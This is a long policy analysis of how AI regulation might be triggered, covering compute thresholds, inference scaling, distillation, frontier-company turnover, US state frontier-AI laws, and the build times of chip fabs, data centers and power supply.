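*AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index of capabilities. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason, according to the group's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

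A small model could now be highly capable, so a compute threshold could miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft researchers who put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. A standard formula, also used in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), estimates training compute at about six operations per parameter per token of training data. If OpenAI trained a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

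SB 1047 also limited coverage to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. Legislators added this condition because critics expected ordinary models to cross 10^26 FLOP as computing became cheaper. But a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so the amendment could only remove models from coverage, not add small models with strong abilities.

Newer models do not always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this drop, but a regulator ranking OpenAI's models by training compute in late 2025 would have put GPT-5 below the older GPT-4.5.

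### Deciding what counts as training

Reasoning models also made a developer's total harder to check. By mid-2025 industry observers thought that post-training took 10 to 20% of training compute, and many expected its share to grow. Definitions of training compute differ on whether to include post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude it, while the EU's threshold applies to the cumulative total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and spends 15% of the total on post-training, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. The model then exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if post-training counts.

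A broad definition still leaves open which compute to count. Besides artificial training data and restarted runs, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include compute used on an experimental technique that added nothing to the model's abilities. They also note that future models may keep learning while people use them. Counting all the compute used to run such a model as training would eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold, however weak it was, but counting none of it would leave out real training.

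Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer these questions, but they worry that US states would answer them differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that a neighboring state's similar law leaves out. Countries that had signed the same treaty could easily have the same problem.

Developers near the threshold would also have a reason to prefer whatever way of counting compute keeps them below it. Toner and Fist expected this in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023) and compared it to the US requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people and businesses to split large transactions into smaller ones.

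### Paying for capability after training

The two main ways to use inference compute are to have a model reason for longer in a single attempt, and to have it make many attempts and then pick the best or most common answer. Both became more useful as models improved. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that earlier language models gained little from either because their answers were too weak and they handled long chains of reasoning badly.

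*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), gives the fullest account of what this means for regulation. Ord draws on studies which found that ten times as much inference compute often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude). Suppose a model is trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is well below every threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference. By Ord's rule, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which he rounds to 10^27 and which is well above every threshold.

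This exchange rate has limits, because many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference adds nothing, and raising that plateau takes research. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to verify, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. But the plateaus were rising quickly when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Ord thought Deep Research, a product based on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP.

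Someone with a single important question can afford to use far more inference compute on it than a company with millions of customers could use on every question. In Ord's simplified arithmetic, a typical model learns from about 10^13 tokens and writes about 10^3 tokens in an answer, so one answer would have to be around 10 billion times longer than usual to use as much compute as pre-training. The people a safety rule most needs to stop, such as a group working on one weapon, may therefore be the ones who can most easily afford a very large increase in inference.

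Inference also affects testing duties. A test before release shows what a model can do with the amount of inference the testers used. A customer who later uses a thousand times more inference on a task may get abilities the testers never saw, even though nobody has altered the model. A testing duty would have to specify how much inference to use, and that amount would go out of date as computing became cheaper.

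Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference. Ord considers counting inference compute toward the thresholds, but sees a serious difficulty. Thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't. If inference counted, a model's legal status would depend on how it was being used, so the law might cover it for one customer and not for another.

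Ord suggests a second, lower threshold as a possible fix. The rule would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above perhaps 10^24 FLOP whose post-training had prepared it to benefit from large amounts of inference. On the rough estimate above, o1-mini would fall between the two thresholds. Ord admits that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

This fix has also become outdated. In early 2025, only some models were trained for reasoning. Within months, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, practically every frontier company had copied OpenAI's approach. If nearly all new models meet the post-training condition, the lower threshold applies to nearly all of them, and the rule covers many more models than its drafters intended.

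Ord also considered what would happen if developers spent most of the extra inference during training. A reasoning model could write high-quality training data for its successor. Or a developer could let a model think for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers without thinking as long, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind did something similar with its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which within 72 hours beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Ord thought such training would cross the EU's threshold, but that the Act would require oversight only once the company deployed the model. Ansari cites researchers who conclude that the Act also applies to models a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions.

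The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and by mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord took seriously the possibility that pre-training had stopped growing at about the size of GPT-4, and that part of his scenario has not come true. But his argument about thresholds requires only that inference can make up for a shortage of training compute, not that pre-training stop.

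### Distillation and falling prices

Distillation can also produce a capable model with little training compute. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and needed 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

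A small model trained on a larger model's output depends on a large training run that somebody else may have paid for, but a compute threshold counts only the small run. Regulators could add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. But AI-written text is common on the internet, and almost any model trained on it might then be assigned a frontier model's total.

Distillation also makes checking harder, since people can run small models almost anywhere, including on home computers that data center inspections would miss. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

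Ord suggests that open-weight models are less worrying if their best performance takes huge amounts of inference, because the people who download them have to pay for it, which makes the models less attractive to ordinary users and to criminals. This protection weakens as inference gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

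If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 in inference now would cost about $59 in two years. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. They also found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra. Two years later, the rate is less than fivefold a year.

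An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also found that the cost of running the best models was rising because they use more inference. The newest abilities may therefore be expensive at first, which would give governments some time before they become widely affordable. At any of these rates, that is less time than most treaties take to enter into force.

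### Long-running agents and agent teams

An agent runs in a loop, checking the result of each action before choosing the next, sometimes for hours or days. The software around the model, often called scaffolding, gives it tools and memory. In a team of agents, one typically divides up a task and the others work on the parts at the same time. In August 2025, Epoch AI noted that many such teams still relied on elaborate written instructions, and expected developers to start training agents to work together.

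Compute thresholds miss much of what a team of models adds. A hundred copies of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP still count as one model trained with that much compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators shouldn't assume that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model. The size of a team depends on how many copies somebody can afford to run. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold (listed in *Our latest work*, November 2026).

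Agents also make it less clear who should carry out a duty. A customer can give a model new tools and a memory, creating a system that the developer never tested. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the EU's requirements might also apply to companies that modify a model in this way. The law would then cover the people who know most about the finished system, but also many small firms.

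Inspectors would have particular trouble with agents. Ord points out that training works best when the chips are together in one data center, but developers can spread inference over many. Inference also consists of huge numbers of short requests, and reading them intrudes on users' privacy. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. But he judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself, which is the case treaty inspectors would most need to handle.

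### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of a each year, a capability that takes T FLOP of training today will take T/a^t after t years. For a long time the usual estimate of a was about 3, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects separate estimates close to that. With a = 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

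Some newer estimates are much higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of about 10× per year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and got 16× or 60× depending on how it averaged the trends. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated only about 1.6× per year, but it held the amount of data and model size fixed.

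| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training compute after three years for what takes 10^25 FLOP now | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.9 years |
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

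The smallest numbers in the table are hard to believe, because the formula assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing important innovations one at a time. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas an earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the rest appears only in large runs. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP may therefore never be achievable in a run 100,000 times smaller.

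Ho also thinks that much of the measured gain comes from better data, including data written by other models. Whether a developer saves compute through better data or better algorithms makes no difference to a threshold, but it does affect which developers can save it. A company that learns from the leaders' models can catch up with little compute but may not be able to go further by itself.

The other important rate is the growth of the largest training runs. If these grow g-fold a year and a company's own runs grow equally fast, a company whose largest run is k times smaller than today's frontier run will match today's frontier run after ln k / ln g years. With Epoch AI's figure of g = 5, a company 10 times behind needs about 1.4 years and one 100 times behind needs about 2.9. With g = 4, the company 10 times behind would need about 1.7 years. Growth may not be that steady. Ho wrote in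 February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

But a company can match today's best model with a smaller training run, because the compute needed to do so falls each year. Suppose a company's largest run uses k times less compute than the best model's did. If its runs grow by a factor of g each year and the compute needed falls by a factor of a, it will match that model in ln k / ln(ag) years. With a = 10 and g = 5, a company 10 times behind takes about seven months. Even with a = 2, it takes only a year.

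The two rates also move the right threshold in opposite directions. Suppose regulators set it at 10^25 FLOP, which is both the size of the largest training run at the time and the compute needed for some dangerous capability. To keep covering only the largest models, they have to raise the threshold fivefold a year, to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. To keep covering every model with the dangerous capability, they have to lower it tenfold a year, to 10^22 FLOP by then. These two figures are more than 100,000 times apart, and even with a = 2 they would be 1,000 times apart.

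An agency with the power to update a compute threshold would still need to know what the threshold is for. In 2023, Toner and Fist distinguished between regulating models more advanced than any yet built and regulating models above some level of risk. They thought the first was more feasible, mainly as a way to help governments see and understand what was coming. Legislators have seldom made this distinction explicit. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that most supporters of SB 1047 defended its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, and that no research had shown that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

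### How many models cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning counted 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's data showed 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, including 2 above 10^26. To forecast later totals, Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the industry would have and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

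| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, and the number added each year also rises. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. The forecasts could still overstate a regulator's workload. The EU, for example, would not apply its law to a model available only in China and may not count image generators as general-purpose AI. They could also understate it, because the underlying database includes only notable models and the forecasts leave out modified versions.

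Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing more easily around that number than around a total that more than triples in three years. But like any relative definition of the frontier, it would stop covering dangerous models once much larger ones were trained.

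A threshold that was lowered as algorithms became more efficient would have the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning's data already contained 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023, and they say the database misses many models of that size. By the time developers could train a model with a dangerous capability using only 10^23 FLOP, most of the models above that figure would probably be harmless, and regulators would have to sort through all of them.

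### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Kumar and Manning describe a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for regulators to examine more closely. Ansari argues that regulating training is no longer enough, but still calls thresholds a useful pre-screen. Toner and Fist doubted from the start that thresholds would be a complete solution. The EU's AI Act partly follows this reasoning, since its threshold only creates a presumption.

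A filter that makes mistakes in both directions can still be useful if the closer examination corrects them. Wrongly including a harmless model matters little if the duty is light, but missing a dangerous one is worse because the regulator may never look at it. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if somebody notices which ones need it.

Regulators can still use training compute to identify the companies making the largest investments. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest one accounted for 90% of all training compute. Spending has grown greatly since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Few companies can afford to spend that much, and those that do would find it hard to hide.

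A model's training compute could therefore still trigger duties for the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. OpenAI had trained much larger models than o1-mini, so such a rule could have covered o1-mini too, depending on the threshold. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A company-wide rule with the EU's threshold would have covered OpenAI when it released o1-mini, but one with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered no company.

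## Whether the same companies stay at the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that frontier companies change far more slowly than their models, and the record from 2023 to 2026 allows a rough test. The companies at the very top have mostly stayed the same, but the group a few months behind them has changed a great deal.

### Who led in each year

By the end of 2023, three companies had each trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI, Google and the US start-up Inflection. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers. The nine newcomers were Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, France's Mistral, the oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

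A fixed compute threshold makes entry look easier than it was, because the same amount of compute gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI also uses a relative definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. In the mid-2025 estimates, the developers with the five largest training runs were xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, although several of the newest models had no estimate.

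Test scores give a different list. The table shows how leading models available at the end of 2025 scored on Epoch AI's capability index, and whether each model's developer was on two earlier lists. One names the companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Company | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 | Index score, end of 2025 |
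|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 149.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 147.4 (Grok 4) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Alibaba | No | No | 145.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Moonshot | No | No | 145.6 (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | 144.6 (GLM-4.7) |

The frontier had three companies if it is defined as scoring within 5 points of the leader, and five if the cutoff is 8 points, which Epoch AI equates with about four months of progress. With a cutoff of 10 points, it had eight companies, four of them Chinese. The scores have margins of error of several points, so a company near a cutoff could fall on either side of it.

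The leading companies changed little in 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had the five best models, followed by Google. In November, rankings differed on first place. Anthropic's newest model led in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. A rule that covers both companies would apply the same way whichever one led.

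Two of the three companies from 2023 are still near the top, Anthropic has joined them, and Inflection has dropped out. A company can also come back. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists no Meta model after July 2024 in its timeline of important open-weight releases. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that scored about 4 points below OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index.

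The Seoul list, in which governments named companies in advance, only partly matches later lists of leading AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the closest thing so far to an international rule addressed to particular developers. According to the UK government's announcement, 16 companies signed at first. Only eight of them appear on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which leaves out IBM, Samsung and the Canadian company Cohere, among others. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the commitments in February 2025. The expanded Seoul list included all three companies at the top of the October 2026 ranking, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

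### Newcomers from China

Turnover has been much faster among developers of open-weight models. Lambert lists four important releases for 2023, all from Meta or Mistral. He lists none from either company between August 2024 and August 2026, when nearly all the releases on his list came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Interconnects AI counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes the market for open models as far more crowded.

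DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were all founded in 2023, and by February 2025 xAI had trained the first model above 10^26 FLOP. All three companies reached the frontier, or came close to it, in less time than many treaties take to enter into force.

They did so with very different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored 148.2, slightly above xAI's Grok 4, which had come out six months earlier and had taken about 86 times as much compute. Revenue is also a poor guide to which companies can keep up. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

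Following the leading companies costs far less than leading, which helps explain why the leaders have stayed the same while the group behind them keeps changing. The crowded field that Caputo worried about has emerged only among the followers.

### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight release lagged behind closed models. The lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

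On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after Anthropic reached the same score. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured the lag in other ways.

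| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. When Artificial Analysis revised its index to rely mostly on private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. The shorter estimates probably make open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

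Even ten months is short for a rule that covers only the leading companies. Suppose one of them trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and the rule requires the company to restrict access to it. By Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capabilities, someone else will publish a model with similar skills six or seven months later. Anyone with the right hardware can then run that second model, and the first company can't stop them.

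Such a rule would still give governments some warning, because tests of the leaders' models show roughly what open models will be able to do a few months later. The warning could come earlier if companies also had to report on models they had not released. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score privately before any public model does, so his figures may understate how long open models take to match a leading company's first success.

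### When a company changes its legal form

A company can reorganize without becoming harder to regulate. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The owners and their rights changed, but regulators still knew which company was training the models and where to send a legal notice.

New York's law on frontier developers, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, provides for such changes. The New York State Senate's text requires a large developer to file a statement of who it is, who owns it and whom officials can contact. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information changes materially. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners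 of 50% or more. Anthropic's new corporate form may therefore reduce what the company must disclose, but it doesn't affect whether the law covers the company.

Inflection is a harder case, because the company survived after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later. A rule that named Inflection would still have applied to the company, but no longer to the team it was meant to reach. A rule with general criteria would still have reached that team, provided that Microsoft met the criteria.

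### Whom the state laws cover

Three US states have passed laws with such criteria. California's SB 53 is already in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three use the two thresholds from California's law. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties fall on companies in this second group.

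New York's law originally also covered distilled models, Maldonado reports, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change also reduced the number of companies that count as large.

The compute trigger excludes the most companies. The next table shows each developer's largest training run among Epoch AI's estimates, which cover 2023 to early 2026. Some of these estimates are speculative, and many recent models have no estimate.

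| Company | Largest estimated training run | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |
| OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% |

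OpenAI and Google have probably crossed the threshold with models whose training compute hasn't been estimated. OpenAI at least acts as though the laws apply to it. It endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But DeepSeek and Moonshot could have used more than 15 times as much compute to train their models in the table and stayed below the threshold. Their newer models may use more compute, though no one outside the companies knows exactly how much.

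The trigger can also miss American models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, uses about 55 billion parameters for each token it processes. By the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly all the text in the world by the estimate Caputo cites. Ergo is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model under these laws, and they would cover Amazon only if it had trained a larger model.

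None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. Crowell & Moring conclude that each applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. New York's law also treats making a model available for copying as deployment, which seems to include publishing its weights. DeepSeek would thus escape the laws because its training compute is below the threshold, not because it is in China. If a later DeepSeek model crossed the threshold, New York could seek up to $1 million for a first violation but might struggle to collect from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

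The revenue trigger also produces odd results. Alibaba would meet it easily because of its online shopping business, while an independent laboratory with an equally capable model might not. The test is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a developer that first earns $500 million during 2027 won't count as large until January 2028. By then, open-weight models may have caught up with the models it released in spring 2027.

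Critics of the Illinois bill worried instead that it would cover too many companies. In WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, one opponent argued that small companies that adapt a large open model could count as frontier developers. The wording allows this reading, because the computing total includes both the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to an existing model. If courts accept this reading, a small company that modified a very large open model would have some duties, while DeepSeek might have none.

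A trigger based on spending would fix only some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would count a frontier developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, it would cover a well-funded laboratory before it had many customers, but it might have missed Anthropic in 2023, when the company spent $433 million on computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, so the company would have met the spending threshold in 2024. The bill also keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so it would not cover the Chinese laboratories however much they spent.

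Legislators have made the triggers hard to correct quickly. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. Covering DeepSeek or Moonshot would probably require lowering the compute threshold, and the bill's summary mentions no power to do that.

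## How long chip factories, data centers and power supply take to build

DeepSeek and Moonshot can stay below a compute threshold, but they still need chips, and the chips need buildings and electricity. A rule could therefore refer to physical sites, which take years to build and which officials can locate. But although a data center may take two years to build, the world's stock of AI computing more than doubles every year, and the owner of a finished site can hand it to a different developer within weeks.

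### From lithography machines to finished chips

The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its yearly capacity for the standard version at about 65 machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported in October that some customers were eager to secure orders for 2030 and that demand would probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028.

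The machines go into chip factories, or fabs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts," according to SemiWiki. TSMC raised its planned investment from about $40 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, but most of that spending won't lead to more chips for years.

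TSMC has built chip factories faster in Taiwan than in the United States. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and started volume production there in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024. In December 2022, TSMC announced that it had started building the second, and techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts volume production there in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting older equipment in Taiwan to its newer 3-nanometer process, which adds capacity without a new building.

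A finished processor must then be joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can move data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Demand for it is growing about 80% a year, and TSMC is trying to triple its capacity, t.media reports.

The memory itself is scarce. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reported that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expected the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and thought supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Team Group benefits when customers hurry to order, but others describe the same problem. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, traces shortages in several industries to AI developers' demand for high-bandwidth memory, but also warns that manufacturers could end up with too much capacity.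 In early December, the market research firm IDC said that supply agreements and AI orders already accounted for about half of available memory capacity.

### Buildings and electricity

Data centers take less time to build than chip factories. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for Epoch AI's data, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so some of these times are partly assumed.

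The best-known example of a quickly built data center is Colossus 1, the first Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. The company said in 2024 that it had taken 122 days to build. xAI put the chips in a former Electrolux appliance factory, so it did not have to clear land or put up a building, although SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the site, which SpaceXAI now owns, as "built from the ground up". xAI also brought in mobile gas turbines to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. Construction and grid connection usually take the most time, and few companies will find a suitable empty factory.

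Meta put up five large tents instead of ordinary buildings next to its data center in New Albany, Ohio, and expected to finish them within a year, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The first five ordinary buildings there took two to three years, though it is unclear whether that means each building or all five together.

Data center plans also slip. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, during 2026. By the end of November, three had probably done so, based on Epoch AI's later estimates and its usual allowance for cooling.

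Supplying a site with electricity can take longer than constructing the building that uses it. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. It also found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Generating power on site avoids some of this delay, but large gas turbines are also scarce. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, was selling them for delivery in 2028 and later. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, nearly all sites that generate their own power eventually join the grid, so on-site power mostly allows them to open sooner.

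Scarce electricity also affects where companies build. According to the Institute for Progress, limited power in the US is pushing developers to look abroad, for example to Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A national rule about sites would cover fewer of them if developers build abroad, which is a reason to want an international rule.

Memory looks like the tightest constraint on AI computing power at the end of 2026, followed closely by TSMC's fabs and packaging lines. The case for electricity as the main worldwide limit is weaker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) But the estimate assumes that chips take three months to install, so it can't show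 whether the other 4 million were waiting for power. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle either, at least for Anthropic, whose expansion Epoch AI examined in August 2026.

### How fast the total grows and how fast a site's use can change

Total AI computing power has grown quickly despite long construction times, because companies build many facilities at once and fill each one with better chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

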